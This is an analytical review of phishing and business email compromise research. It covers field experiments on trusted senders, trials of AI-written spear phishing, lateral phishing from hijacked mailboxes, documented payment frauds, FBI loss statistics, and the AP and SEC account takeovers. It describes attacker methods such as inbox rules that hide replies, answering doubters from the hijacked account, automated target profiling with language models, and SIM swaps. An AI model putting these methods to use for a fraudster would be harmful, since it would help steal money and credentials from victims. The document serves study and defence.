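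In every subject, students gave up their passwords more often when the message seemed to come from a friend than when it came from a stranger. The gap was widest in the sciences, where 77 of the 96 students who got the friend's message gave a password and none of the 17 who got the stranger's did. Men complied more often when the friend was a woman (68%) than when the friend was a man (53%), while the friend's sex made almost no difference for women. About 70% of the successful logins came within the first 12 hours, so a warning sent the next day would have come too late for most victims. After each login, the site displayed a message that the server was overloaded and the student should try again later. Many did, some more than 80 times.

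### Why the ratio does not travel

The ratio of 4.5 is hard to compare with other results because such ratios depend on the baseline. Compliance cannot pass 100%, so a sender could raise it at most about sixfold from a baseline of 16% and twofold from a baseline of 50%. When almost nobody complies with a stranger, a gain of a few percentage points produces a very large ratio.

In the bell-curve model used above for the laboratory results, the two Indiana rates lie about 1.57 standard deviations apart. The table shows the same shift applied to a very wary population and a very trusting one.

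| Share who comply with a stranger | Share who comply with a friend | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 22 | 21 points |
| 16% (Indiana) | 72% | 4.5 | 56 points |
| 50% | 94% | 1.9 | 44 points |

A friend's name has the same effect on people in each row, yet one researcher would report a 22-fold increase and another less than a doubling. The difference in percentage points is more useful for estimating losses because it gives the number of extra victims per hundred messages, but it also depends on the baseline.

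A shift of 1.57 is at least twice the pooled laboratory estimates of a credible source's effect. The shift may be larger because a friend's name is a stronger cue, but clicking a link and logging in also takes only a few seconds and requires no change of opinion.

### The email from nobody

A programming mistake produced one of the more informative results. Jagatic and colleagues had planned another version of the attack, in which a student would receive a message that a friend was forwarding from a circle of mutual friends. Because of the error, each message went to the student who had supposedly started the chain and named someone else as the addressee. For example, a student called Bob would have received an email apparently written by Bob and meant for Frank.

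Even so, 139 of the 260 students who got this confused message (53%) entered their passwords. That is 18 points below the rate for a friend's email and 37 points above the rate for a stranger's, so the message kept about two thirds of the friend's advantage even though its social story made no sense.

Trust in a friend cannot directly explain why Bob obeyed a message that appeared to come from himself. Some students may have seen familiar names and read no further. Others may have wanted to know what was being sent under their name, and comments on the project's blog show that some thought the message was a virus. The comparison is also imperfect, because the researchers picked especially well-connected students for this version, who might respond differently to any message. Still, the result suggests that curiosity and habit contributed to the 72%, along with belief in the friend's honesty.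 The distinction hardly matters to a thief, who can exploit all three with a hijacked account.

### What the Indiana result can and cannot be applied to

The targets were young students whom the researchers had selected for how much they disclosed online. A real attacker might select targets the same way, but accounts clerks in their forties may be harder to fool, or at least fooled by different things. The students risked a password rather than an employer's money, and they were using email in 2005, before most people had taken security training.

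The researchers forged the friends' addresses without access to their accounts. Today a forged message, unlike one from a hijacked account, would often fail authentication, so the Indiana attack would probably do worse. But to many students the forgery looked like a hijacking. They insisted afterwards that the researchers must have broken into their email accounts, because they could think of no other way to explain a message from a friend's address.

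The invented stranger had a university address, which Jagatic and colleagues thought might explain why as many as 16% complied. The 56-point difference therefore compares a friend with an unknown member of the same university, and probably understates the advantage an outsider would gain by taking over an insider's mailbox.

### Later tests of the sender

Later work agrees more on the direction of the effect than on its size. Moody, Galletta and Dunn (2017), in *Which phish get caught*, found that emails from a known source significantly raised people's susceptibility to phishing, in an analysis that also accounted for personality traits such as curiosity and appetite for risk. Jagatic and colleagues cited an experiment at the West Point military academy in which 80% of 400 cadets followed a link about their grades from a fictitious colonel. The cadets could not have known the colonel, so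 rank may persuade people even when the sender is a stranger, but the 80% figure does not separate the effect of rank from the cadets' interest in their grades.

The broadest summary, Sommestad and Karlzén's *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility*, covers 48 papers. It found that emails from strangers succeeded 36% of the time and emails from supposedly trustworthy senders only 20%, which seems to contradict the findings above. But those averages compare studies with different people, topics and requests, and Sommestad and Karlzén attribute the surprising result to such differences. For example, one study might test a stranger's message on untrained students, and another a bank's message on employees who had just finished a course. Only eight of the 48 papers clearly described a control group.

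Comparisons within a single study are more reliable. Across 13 of these, adapting a message to its recipients, typically by making the sender more familiar, multiplied the success rate by 1.5 (margin of error 1.1 to 2.0), well below Indiana's 4.5. Changing the story of the scam had a larger effect, a ratio of 5.9 across 39 comparisons, but this figure is inflated because Sommestad and Karlzén always divided the more successful scam's rate by the less successful one's. A request that suits the recipients may therefore matter more than a familiar name. If so, a thief who can read the mailbox has an advantage.

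### The channel as a cue

People may also trust a message because of where it arrives. Shortly after New Year 2014, a German team sent 1,255 university students a short note about a party, with a link to photographs and a request not to share them with anyone who hadn't been there. The senders were invented and had common names such as Sabrina Müller. Benenson, Gassmann and Landwirth (2017), in *Unpacking Spear Phishing Susceptibility*, reported that 194 of the 975 students who got the note by email clicked the link (20%), compared with 119 of the 280 who got it as a Facebook message (42.5%).

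The channel may not explain this difference, because the researchers did not assign it at random. They recruited the email group through one university's mailing list and the Facebook group through student groups at several universities. In their previous experiment, with 398 participants, more people clicked by email (56%) than on Facebook (38%). The Facebook rate was similar in the two experiments, while the email rate fell by 36 points. Benenson and colleagues suspected, without direct evidence, that the greeting caused the drop. The earlier message addressed people by their first name, while the later one began only with "Hey!" If they are right, a first name matters much more in email, where a stranger is not expected to know it, than on Facebook, where it is on display.

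Some other cues on Facebook had no measurable effect. A sender whose profile had photographs, posts and friends did no better than one with an empty profile (39% against 46%, a difference that could be due to chance).

The follow-up survey is more useful than the click rates for understanding how people used the sender's name. Of 502 people who said they had not clicked, about half gave the unknown sender as a reason. Of 117 who admitted clicking, 34% mentioned curiosity, 27% said the message fitted their New Year's Eve, and 16% thought they knew or might know the sender. The researchers had chosen common names in the hope of this last response. Several clickers instead trusted the context of the message. One explained, "I have never received spam at the university email address before", and four considered the link safe because its numerical address belonged to the university. Only three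 of the people who did not click said that a dangerous message can also come from a sender one knows.

### When AI writes the message

Several recent trials have kept the sender a stranger and changed who writes the text. They mostly concern spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to a particular person. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people, mainly around universities, with a $5 gift card and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They then assigned them at random to four groups of about 25:

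| Email | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, lightly adapted | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written and sent by AI without human help | 54% |
| Written by AI, with a person able to correct it | 56% |

The AI system searched the web for information about each target, compiled a profile of the person's work and interests, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write an email based on it. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. The same work took the researchers about 34 minutes per person by hand, while the AI did it for about four cents.

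The groups were so small that the 12% represents three people, and the true gap between human and AI emails could be more than 25 points in either direction. The human experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person, so the equal scores do not show equal skill at the same task. The trial did not vary the sender independently of the text, but participants named the sender as suspicious more often than any other feature. The emails came from a domain that the researchers had set up, and an attacker using a stolen mailbox would remove that reason for suspicion.

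*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial with 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. All the emails came from outside the university, under the names of invented people connected with conferences, training courses, exchange programmes and similar activities. Language models searched the web for each employee's address, summarised what they found and wrote a personal email. Of the people who received a personal email, 10.0% clicked. Among thousands of others who received generic emails, 3.7% clicked on one written by AI and 4.1% on one written by a human.

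Czybik and colleagues describe this as nearly tripling the click rate, but most recipients of the generic emails had no public profile, and such people may click less anyway. The researchers also sent generic emails to a few hundred employees who did have public profiles. About 7% of that group clicked on the AI's generic email. By this comparison, personalisation multiplied the click rate by about one and a half, though the estimate is rough because it rests on about 300 people.

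A senior phishing researcher also wrote emails to 100 of the employees by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. These emails used the same set of invented senders as the AI's, and 24.2% of recipients clicked. Better text therefore raised the click rate by about 14 percentage points, even though the sender was a stranger. The AI text came from small open models that could run on a single graphics card, and employees had been warned that a phishing exercise was coming. Both probably lowered the rates, and a criminal using one of the leading models of late 2026 could expect more than 10% of recipients to click.

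The AI-generated emails worked worst on employees with the longest profiles, of whom 6.3% clicked, compared with more than 12% of the rest. Czybik and colleagues compared the profiles with the emails and found that long profiles led the models to paraphrase and drift off topic, so the emails contained fewer concrete details. People with long public profiles, such as professors, may also have learned to ignore unsolicited email because they get more of it.

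Success rates from different trials cannot be compared to measure how good AI has become. The personalised AI emails had a 54% success rate among volunteers who expected marketing and 10% among forewarned university staff. An earlier trial, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), had 112 participants. Czybik and colleagues report that its GPT-4 emails had success rates of up to 44%, compared with up to 79% for emails that people had designed using psychological techniques.

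Other researchers have surveyed people instead of sending them deceptive messages. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked people how suspicious they found AI-written emails, citing the ethical problems of testing such emails on their actual targets. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) asked participants, who knew the messages were simulated, whether they would open the link. Such answers can rank messages by how convincing they look, but they are poor evidence of what a busy person does with an unexpected email. They also leave the effect of a known sender almost entirely untested, because the messages don't come from a participant's real colleague. The researchers' caution is understandable, since the Indiana experiment drew angry comments from students who called it unethical, and some people whose names had been used in the messages thought their own computers had a virus.

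### A supervisor against an unknown colleague

One large trial varied both the apparent sender and the author of the text. In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) worked with the security team of a large American university, which regularly tests its staff with fake phishing. They studied lateral phishing, in which a thief uses a hijacked account to deceive its owner's colleagues and contacts. The security team let the test emails past the university's filters so they would look like genuine internal mail.

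Each of 9,129 employees got one of six emails. A professional communicator wrote three of them, and GPT-4 wrote the other three from the same instructions. The researchers then made small changes to the human versions so that sender, subject and urgency matched the GPT-4 versions. One pair of emails, supposedly from the employee's own supervisor, asked for details about professional development. Another pair, from a university office, offered glasses for a coming solar eclipse, and the third, from an unknown colleague, offered a remote job.

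| Apparent sender | Clicked, human text | Clicked, AI text | Entered data, human text | Entered data, AI text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own supervisor | 21.7% | 21.3% | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| University office | 6.7% | 10.3% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Unknown colleague | 4.5% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.9% |

Who wrote the text made little difference. Over all six emails, the AI's click rate was 12.2% against 10.9%, and it did significantly better only with the eclipse email. By contrast, the click rate for the supervisor's email was 17 percentage points higher than for the unknown colleague's.

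Entering data is the outcome closest to what Jagatic and colleagues measured. About 10.9% of employees entered data when the message seemed to come from their supervisor, and 1.1% when it seemed to come from the unknown colleague. The ratio of about 10 is more than twice the Indiana ratio, but the difference of 10 percentage points is less than a fifth of the Indiana difference, so comparing ratios alone can be misleading. On the bell-curve scale, the supervisor's advantage is about 1.1 standard deviations, against 1.57 for the friend.

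The supervisor's name accounts for only part of that advantage, because the request changed along with the sender. Fake job offers were the most common phishing attack at this university, and staff got weekly emails about current scams, so many would have recognised the unknown colleague's message as a scam whoever had sent it. A supervisor might well send a request about professional development, too, and some victims had discussed the subject with theirs earlier the same day. Sending the same request in both names would have been a cleaner test.

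The trial gives no sign that fluent AI writing makes a hijacked account more or less valuable. The supervisor's email gained 17.2 points in clicks over the unknown colleague's with the human texts and 16.5 with the AI texts, and the difference between those gains is well within its margin of error of about three points either way. But the human author was a professional who made no clumsy mistakes for AI to remove, and GPT-4 was asked for a generic email and was given no information about the recipients. The result might differ for a fraudster with poor English, or for a model given the supervisor's sent mail.

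Of the 463 employees who entered data, 34 later filled in a questionnaire. Their average agreement that the internal address had influenced their decision to trust the email was 4.77, on a scale where 5 meant strong agreement. The email's relevance scored 4.35 and its urgency 3.43. All but one said they had checked the message before entering data. They commonly checked the sender's address or the wording, and some looked for spelling mistakes.

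## Records of hijacked mailboxes and payment fraud

A person who doubts an email can reply to ask whether it is genuine. In an attack on several energy companies, the intruder controlled the mailbox where such questions arrived, and answered them. Microsoft investigated the attack, and The Hacker News (2026), a cybersecurity news site, reported the findings in January 2026.

### An intruder who replied to doubters

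According to Microsoft, the attack went as follows:

1. An employee received a phishing email from an address at an organisation the company trusted. Someone had probably hijacked that address beforehand. The email looked like a routine notice about a document on SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, and its link went to a SharePoint address that required a login.
2. The link led to a page that asked for the employee's login details, the opening move in session theft.
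3. The intruder signed in to the employee's account from another internet address and created a rule that deleted all incoming mail and marked it as read.
4. The intruder sent more than 600 emails with a new phishing link to the employee's contacts inside and outside the company and to mailing lists, choosing recipients from recent threads in the inbox.
5. The intruder watched for delivery failures and out-of-office replies and deleted them.
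6. Some recipients wrote back to question whether the email was authentic. The intruder read their messages, replied, and then deleted both the questions and the answers.
7. Colleagues who had clicked the new link faced the same kind of session theft.

The rule and the deletions kept the account's owner from noticing. Some recipients did notice something odd and wrote back to ask about it, which many people would consider sensible. The intruder's answer came from the right address in the same thread, and such a reply can win back people whom the original message failed to fool.

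Microsoft thinks the intruder sent the replies "possibly to falsely confirm" that the email was legitimate. It did not report how many people asked, how many then clicked, or whether anyone lost money. Microsoft does not mention AI, and the intruder did not need it. But answering doubters one at a time takes effort, and many intruders do not do it.

### Lateral phishing at 92 organisations

In *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019) studied what intruders do with hijacked work accounts. They used 113 million emails that employees of 92 organisations sent between April and October 2018. The organisations were customers of Barracuda Networks, an email security company that employed some of the researchers. The team chose 23 of the organisations because they had already reported lateral phishing, and picked the other 69 at random.

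The sender's address in lateral phishing is genuine, so the team's detector had to rely on other signs: how obscure the linked website was, how many people the email went to, whether anyone at the organisation had recently written to a similar group, and whether the text contained any of about 150 phrases common in phishing. A random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, used these signs to classify each email. The website carried 42% of the weight, the number of recipients 34%, and the phrases only 6%, so better writing would do little to help a thief evade this detector. A thief who sent one accounts clerk new bank details, without a link, would evade it entirely.

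The team trained the detector on emails from April to June and tested it on emails from July to October. It caught 96 of 110 known attacks, and employees had reported only 47 of those 96. It also raised 316 false alarms, so about three in four alerts were wrong, but that is less than one a month per organisation.

Across both periods, the team found 154 hijacked accounts at 33 organisations. Intruders used these accounts to send 1,902 phishing emails to about 101,000 people. Of the 69 organisations drawn at random, 10 (14%) had at least one such attack in the seven months. Because the sample is small, the true rate among Barracuda's customers could be from about 8% to 25%, and any attacks that neither the employees nor the detector noticed would make that rate higher.

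Thieves used at least 17 of the 154 accounts (11%) to hijack a total of 23 other accounts at the same organisations. Ho and colleagues counted a success only if a co-worker received the phishing email, the co-worker's account then sent phishing emails itself, and other evidence connected the two, such as an identical subject line soon afterwards. This method misses victims whose accounts the thief used without sending phishing emails, and everyone outside the organisation, who made up more than half of the recipients.

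The 23 new accounts came from about 41,700 colleagues who received the emails, or roughly one in 1,800. That is far lower than the rate in the university trial described above, where 10.9% of employees entered data when a message seemed to come from their supervisor. But the two figures measure different things, because the university let its test emails past the filters and counted everybody who filled in the form, while Ho and colleagues could count only accounts that went on to send phishing themselves.

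The real messages were also much less specific. Only 13 of the 180 attacks in the data (7%) used details about the recipient or the organisation, and only three addressed the recipient by name. Most claimed that somebody had shared a document or that the recipient's account had a problem. For 63 of the 154 hijacked accounts, most recipients had no close connection with the owner. The owner's name would have meant little to these recipients, so the intruders may have wanted the account mainly because mail from it gets past filters.

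Ho and colleagues suggest that generic messages may have worked well enough in 2018 that tailoring was not worth the labour. Tailoring with AI now takes very little labour, as the trial by Heiding and colleagues showed, and a hijacked mailbox offers better material than a web search. The 7% is therefore a baseline from before personalisation became easy, and the share today is probably higher.

The same intruders sent 98% of the attacks on weekdays and most of the attacks during the hours when the account's owner normally sent email, so the time of a message rarely gave it away. Thirty of them deleted their phishing emails, or the replies, within 30 seconds. Of the 107 who received at least one reply, 27 (25%) wrote back to reassure a recipient. One regularly sent short answers such as "Yes I sent it to you". Another described the document, said it was safe and told the recipient to log in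 with an email address and password.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a confirming reply lowers the chance of fraud. In the earlier example with invented numbers, where 20% of frauds came from the real account, 200 of the 9,110 requests from that account were fraudulent, or 2.2%. Suppose the clerk always writes back to ask, the genuine owner always confirms, and a quarter of thieves do. Then 50 of the 8,960 confirmed requests are fraudulent, or 0.56%, and any request that gets no answer is a fraud. If every thief confirms, the chance stays at 2.2%.

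Silence is a weak sign that an account has been hijacked, because real owners are sometimes away. Payment thieves probably reply more often than the intruders of 2018 did, because they have a single target and a large sum at stake, while most of those intruders were emailing hundreds of people to collect passwords. In the attacks that users reported, only 12 of the hijacked accounts sent a fake wire transfer request or a malicious attachment.

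### Two payment frauds on the public record

Frauds against public bodies are often better documented than those against firms, because officials have to explain the missing money. In one such fraud in Puerto Rico, the false request came from a real colleague's account.

Thieves got into the email account of a finance worker at Puerto Rico's Employee Retirement System, according to TechRadar's *Puerto Rico loses millions in email phishing scam*. Writing as this worker, they told other government agencies that the bank account for their payments had changed. Trend Micro, which sells security software, lists the main transfers in *Puerto Rico Loses Millions in Email Scam*. The Industrial Development Company, a government agency, sent $63,000 in December 2019 and more than $2.6 million in January 2020, and the Tourism Company sent $1.5 million in January. TechRadar reported that the agencies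 sent over $4.73 million in total, of which $2.9 million had been frozen.

The largest transfer took place on January 17, according to *Official says Puerto Rico government lost $2.6M in phishing scam* (Coto, 2020). Rubén Rivera, the development company's finance director, reported it to the police on February 12.

The sender's address was correct, so the failure was in the procedure for changing bank details. The development company acted on an emailed change of account, although under the Irish guidance such a request should prompt a phone call. About a month passed between the $63,000 payment and the $2.6 million payment. If the company had phoned the retirement system during that month to ask whether the first payment had arrived, it probably would not have sent the second.

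In the other case, in Arlington, Massachusetts, thieves also hijacked mailboxes but used them differently. They were reading town employees' email when, in September 2023, a contractor on the town's new high school wrote to discuss problems with payments. The thieves then posed as the contractor. Forrester's *Never “Too Small For Cybercriminals”* (2024) notes that they spoofed the contractor's account rather than hijacking it. The town sent them four monthly payments, from October to January.

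Arlington discovered the fraud in February 2024, when the real contractor reported that it had not been paid for months, according to Insurance Journal's *Massachusetts Town Loses $446,000 in Cyber Attack* (2024). The town manager put the loss at $445,945.73 in a memo quoted by Boston 25 News, of which the bank had recovered $3,308. The insurer later paid $100,000, according to ENR's *Massachusetts Town Receives $100K Claim Payout for School Project Cyber Theft*, leaving about $343,000 unrecovered.

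From the hijacked accounts in Arlington, the thieves learned who the contractor was, that the town was paying it, and that the two were already discussing payments, so a message about new payment arrangements would not have been surprising. They did not have the contractor's mailbox, so a close look at the address or a failed authentication check might have exposed them, depending on how they imitated the contractor's address. Neither check could have helped in Puerto Rico, but a call to a known number would have exposed the fraud in both places.

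Puerto Rico's banks had frozen about 61% of the stolen money, while Arlington's bank recovered less than 1%. One likely reason for the difference is timing, because thieves move money on quickly. Puerto Rico's development company went to the police within four weeks of the big transfer, and Arlington learned of its first lost payment after about four months. In 2025 the FBI asked banks to freeze funds in 3,900 fraud cases of various kinds, and they froze 58% of the $1.16 billion involved.

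### What the FBI's totals count

That recovery figure comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which also has the most widely cited totals for business email compromise. IC3 is the Internet Crime Complaint Center, where victims report online crime. Its BEC figures for three years are as follows, with averages calculated from them:

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss per complaint |
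|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

Losses to all online crime reported to the FBI rose by about two thirds over this period, from $12.5 billion to $20.9 billion, while BEC losses rose by 3%. Fluent AI writing tools were available throughout. If they had made payment fraud by email much more profitable, BEC losses might have risen more by the end of 2025. This is weak evidence, because better defences could have offset better frauds, and victims may have become more or less willing to report. The figures also predate the AI models of 2026.

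The BEC total does not measure how much money thieves stole through hijacked accounts, because it also includes fraud that used imitated accounts. The FBI defines BEC as fraud in which criminals compromise email accounts or other means of communication, including phone numbers and meeting apps, through "social engineering or computer intrusion techniques". Its report describes a Missouri victim who was closing on a property in March 2025 and received a "compromised email" from the title company with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million. It also describes homebuyers who wired over $449,000 in August after receiving an email that impersonated their lawyers. The FBI labels both cases as BEC and does not report how many cases there were of each kind.

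The same report has a separate entry for "account takeover", with about 4,700 complaints and $359.7 million in losses. That entry covers criminals who pose as a bank's support staff to get into customers' financial accounts, and does not count hijacked mailboxes.

In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints that it marked as AI-related, with losses of $893 million, mostly from investment scams. Only 135 of these were business email compromise (BEC) complaints, with losses of just over $30 million. They made up about 0.5% of all BEC complaints and 1% of BEC losses.

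A complaint gets the "AI Related" label if it refers to artificial intelligence, so the label depends largely on what the victim noticed and wrote down. A victim may suspect that a voice on the phone was cloned because it sounded slightly wrong or because the real person later denied making the call. A well-written email gives no such clue, and the clerk who paid cannot tell whether the thief or a model wrote it. The FBI's warning that its AI count may be too low therefore probably applies especially to email fraud.

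The 1% is best read as a minimum, because nobody has measured how often victims recognise and mention AI when thieves use it. If they did so in one case out of ten, and the other cases cost about as much on average, AI would be involved in about 10% of BEC losses. If they did so in one case out of fifty, the share would be about half.

Even as a minimum, the figure is uncertain. A complaint that mentions AI does not prove that the thief used it. Investment victims may mention AI because somebody offered them shares in an AI company, though this kind of confusion is less likely with invoice fraud. The average loss in the 135 AI-related BEC complaints was about $224,000, nearly twice the average for all BEC complaints. AI may have made those frauds more effective, but a firm that loses a large sum is also more likely to hire investigators, who might find signs of AI that a smaller victim would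 miss. With so few complaints, a handful of very large losses could also account for the difference.

### A million invoices without a hijacked account

Criminals can impersonate a trusted organisation without hijacking one of its mailboxes. Between August 3 and 5, 2026, criminals sent more than a million emails to businesses, 87.7% of them to users in the United States, asking accounts departments to pay an invoice of nearly $50,000. Microsoft (2026) found no evidence that they had compromised any of the organisations they impersonated.

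Each email seemed to come from the chief executive or another senior manager of the recipient's own company and contained a brief approval of the "invoice below". A detailed invoice for an annual subscription followed, in the style of ServiceNow, a business software company. Its billing section listed the recipient's firm and executive. Two more messages appeared below the invoice, made to look like an earlier discussion of the purchase between the executive and ServiceNow's president. The criminals had registered a look-alike ServiceNow domain on July 31, three days before the emails started.

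The criminals had no access to the managing director's mailbox, so they had to invent a thread about a supplier. With access, they would have found a real one. The invented thread had faults that a careful reader could see. The sender's name did not match the address, and the "forwarded" messages lacked the header lines that a mail program adds when it forwards something. One subject line misspelt "payment". The supposed executive also appeared to forward the invoice after asking for it to go straight to the accounts department without a copy.

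The signs of AI were mostly in the emails' HTML, formatting code that recipients never see. It contained long explanatory comments and neatly labelled sections of the kind that language models tend to produce. Microsoft also counted long dashes and banners made of equals signs as indicators, but these are less convincing because plenty of people type both. It concluded that the evidence suggested AI involvement but did not establish how much of the campaign AI had generated. The invoice numbers and the story hardly changed between targets, so much of the personalisation may have come from filling each company's details into a template, which doesn't require a language model.

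Smalley (2026), in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails*, quotes an engineer at the security company Swimlane who said that AI makes established fraud schemes "more sophisticated and scalable". Microsoft (2026), in its review of email threats in the second quarter, described another automated BEC campaign that reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. That is fewer than two people per organisation on average, so the senders probably picked out particular recipients instead of emailing whole firms.

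Both numbers come from a company that sells protection against such emails, and they are counts of messages, not victims. Microsoft did not report whether anybody paid the ServiceNow invoice. But a campaign like this can be worthwhile even if very few recipients pay. At nearly $50,000 per invoice, one payment for every million emails would probably cover the cost of the domains and email services. The intruder at the energy companies sent about 600 phishing emails, and a thief with that many contacts would need one in 600 to pay to make the same amount. So even if emails from hijacked accounts are far more persuasive, imitators could still take more money overall because they can write to many more people.

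### Attempts that nobody counted

Case reports and complaints mostly record frauds that worked. To learn from them how much a hijacked account helps, an investigator would also need to know how often each kind of fraud failed. Let *n* be the number of attempts and *p* the share that succeed, for hijacked accounts (*h*) and imitated accounts (*i*). Then

$$\frac{\text{victims of hijacked accounts}}{\text{victims of imitated accounts}} = \frac{n_h}{n_i} \times \frac{p_h}{p_i}$$

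The records can at best supply the left-hand side. The effect of hijacking on success is the last fraction, and it could be almost anything. Suppose that police looked closely at 200 payment frauds and found that 100 came from hijacked accounts and 100 from imitated ones. Two invented worlds would both fit:

| | Attempts from hijacked accounts | Share that succeed | Attempts from imitated accounts | Share that succeed |
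|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 1,000 | 10% | 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| World B | 10,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 1% |

Hijacking a trusted account might make a fraud attempt a thousand times more likely to succeed, or it might make no difference. The campaigns of 2026 suggest that accounts that imitate trusted ones send vastly more messages than hijacked accounts do, which would put reality nearer to the first possibility. But this is a guess from a few cases, and a firm's spam filter may stop most of the imitators' emails before any clerk can read them.

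The information needed to settle the matter is split between organisations. Email providers see the attempts but rarely learn who paid, while banks and the police see the payments but not the messages that failed. Ho and colleagues had data on attempts and on one kind of success, newly hijacked accounts, but no matching set of emails from imitated accounts for comparison.

Arlington is unusual because the town disclosed the thieves' failed attempts as well as its losses. SC Media reported that the thieves tried and failed to divert another $5 million, so they got about 8% of the money they sought. If every victim published such a figure, investigators could begin to compare methods. But firms have less reason than towns to publish anything, and a firm that stops a fraud in time may never report it.

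Even a complete list of attempts would not separate the effect of the sender's address from the effect of the information in the mailbox. The Arlington thieves had the information but not the contractor's real address, and still collected four payments. The records cannot show whether they would have obtained any of the other $5 million by using the contractor's own mailbox, because they never did so.

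## Hijacked public accounts and their measurable effects

Email payment fraud happens in private, and outsiders usually learn of it only when a victim comes forward. A hijacked account with millions of followers leaves a better record because the false statement is public. If the statement concerns money, market prices or a ledger of payments also show what people did next. Official documents describe three such takeovers in almost step-by-step detail.

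### Two explosions at the White House

On April 23, 2013, at 1:07:50 pm, the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), one of the world's largest news agencies, falsely posted: "Breaking: Two Explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured."

O'Rourke (2013) notes in *Too Fast for the Market* that AP's hijacked account had 1.9 million followers and that the Boston Marathon bombing eight days earlier made another attack easy to imagine. Users retweeted the message about 4,000 times in less than a minute, according to *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (D'Errico, Stefani and colleagues, 2014). US share prices fell by about 1% in roughly two minutes. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, briefly lost $136.5 billion in value, according to Reuters data in a report carried by the Daily Maverick. AP and the White House then denied the story, and prices recovered about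 as fast as they had fallen.

That sum, often quoted as the cost of the tweet, is the fall in the paper value of all the shares in the index, most of which nobody sold. Only people who sold during the dip lost money, and whoever bought from them gained the same amount.

The Justice Department's *Indictment USA v. Ahmad Umar Agha and Firas Dardar* (2018) blames the takeover on the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group that supported President Bashar al-Assad. It alleges that the group began with a hijacked mailbox at the UN's refugee agency. The hackers used it to email AP staff a link to a fake login page, where at least one employee entered a password that gave the hackers access to AP's Twitter account. The false report therefore depended first on an AP employee trusting the UN address and then on investors trusting AP.

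The group allegedly used the same method on other publishers. At *The Onion*, a satirical news site, it took over an employee's mailbox in May 2013. Managers had just emailed staff to warn them about the hackers and tell them to change their passwords. The hackers sent a copy of that warning from the hijacked mailbox, with a link to a fake password page. At least two employees followed the link. One had administrative access to the site's accounts, which gave the hackers control of its Twitter feed.

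### Who sold first

*Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (2015) attributes the AP crash to trading bots that treated the tweet as bad news within seconds. This was technically possible because since 2009 at least one company had let high-speed trading firms feed tweets into their programs, and other services scored news articles by how positive or negative their words were.

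Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, thought people rather than algorithms had made the first trades. Gandel (2013) reported in *Tweet Retreat* that Hunsader found the first high-frequency trading firms reacted 15 seconds after the tweet, whereas most trading algorithms respond within milliseconds. Most also respond only to particular events, such as the monthly jobs figures. Once people started selling, programs built to follow the market probably joined in. Hunsader said a fifth of trading volume disappeared in 20 seconds.

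The timing favours Hunsader, since 15 seconds is long enough for a person to read twelve words and press a button but very slow for a computer. It doesn't settle the matter, because a program that waited for a certain number of retweets before acting would also have been slow.

If a few people believed the tweet and programs then copied their sales, the 1% fall in price exaggerates how widely investors believed it. People who doubted the tweet also had a reason to sell quickly, because others might believe it. D'Errico and colleagues think that AP's authority and the check mark showing that Twitter had verified the account led investors to act without checking. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

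A simple model shows what else the price leaves out. Suppose investors as a whole give a statement the probability *p*, and that the market would be worth *V* in each case:

$$\text{price change} = (p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}) \times (V_{\text{if true}} - V_{\text{if false}})$$

Before the tweet, the probability that bombs had just gone off in the White House was close to zero. If investors thought such an attack would cut share prices by 5%, a 1% fall means they gave the tweet about a one in five chance of being true. If they thought it would cut prices by only 2%, they gave it an even chance. The 5% and 2% are made up, and nobody knows the real figure, so the fall alone can't show how strongly investors believed the tweet.

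### A false approval from the regulator

In January 2024 investors were waiting for the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, to decide whether to approve spot bitcoin exchange-traded funds. These funds hold bitcoin and sell shares on stock exchanges, so people can invest in bitcoin without owning any. On January 9 the SEC's account on X, formerly Twitter, announced that the agency had approved them.

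The intruders took over the SEC's X account through the phone number linked to it, so they did not need to break into the agency's computers. According to the Justice Department's *Alabama Man Sentenced in Hack of SEC X Account*, Eric Council Jr. printed a fake identity card and used it at a phone shop in Huntsville, Alabama, to get a replacement SIM card for that number. This is called a SIM swap, and it sends the victim's calls and texts to the thief's phone. Council put the card into a new iPhone, received the codes for resetting the account's password, and passed them to accomplices. The account had no second login factor because X's support staff had switched it off in July 2023, at the SEC's request, after trouble logging in, and nobody had switched it back on.

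The SEC (2024) later published this timeline, in US Eastern time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Shortly after 4:00 pm | The intruders get into the account |
| 4:11 pm | They post the false approval |
| About 4:13 pm | They post "$BTC", the symbol for bitcoin, and later delete it |
| 4:26 pm | SEC staff deny the approval from the account of the agency's chair, Gary Gensler |
| 4:42 pm | Staff post a denial on the SEC's own account, having removed the false post |
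| Between 4:40 and 5:30 pm | The intruders lose access |

The false approval announcement went uncorrected for 15 minutes. For up to 16 minutes more, two official accounts may have contradicted each other, and a reader who saw both had to work out which one the agency still controlled. Readers could have checked the SEC's website, since the agency publishes its decisions there first and uses social media only to draw attention to them.

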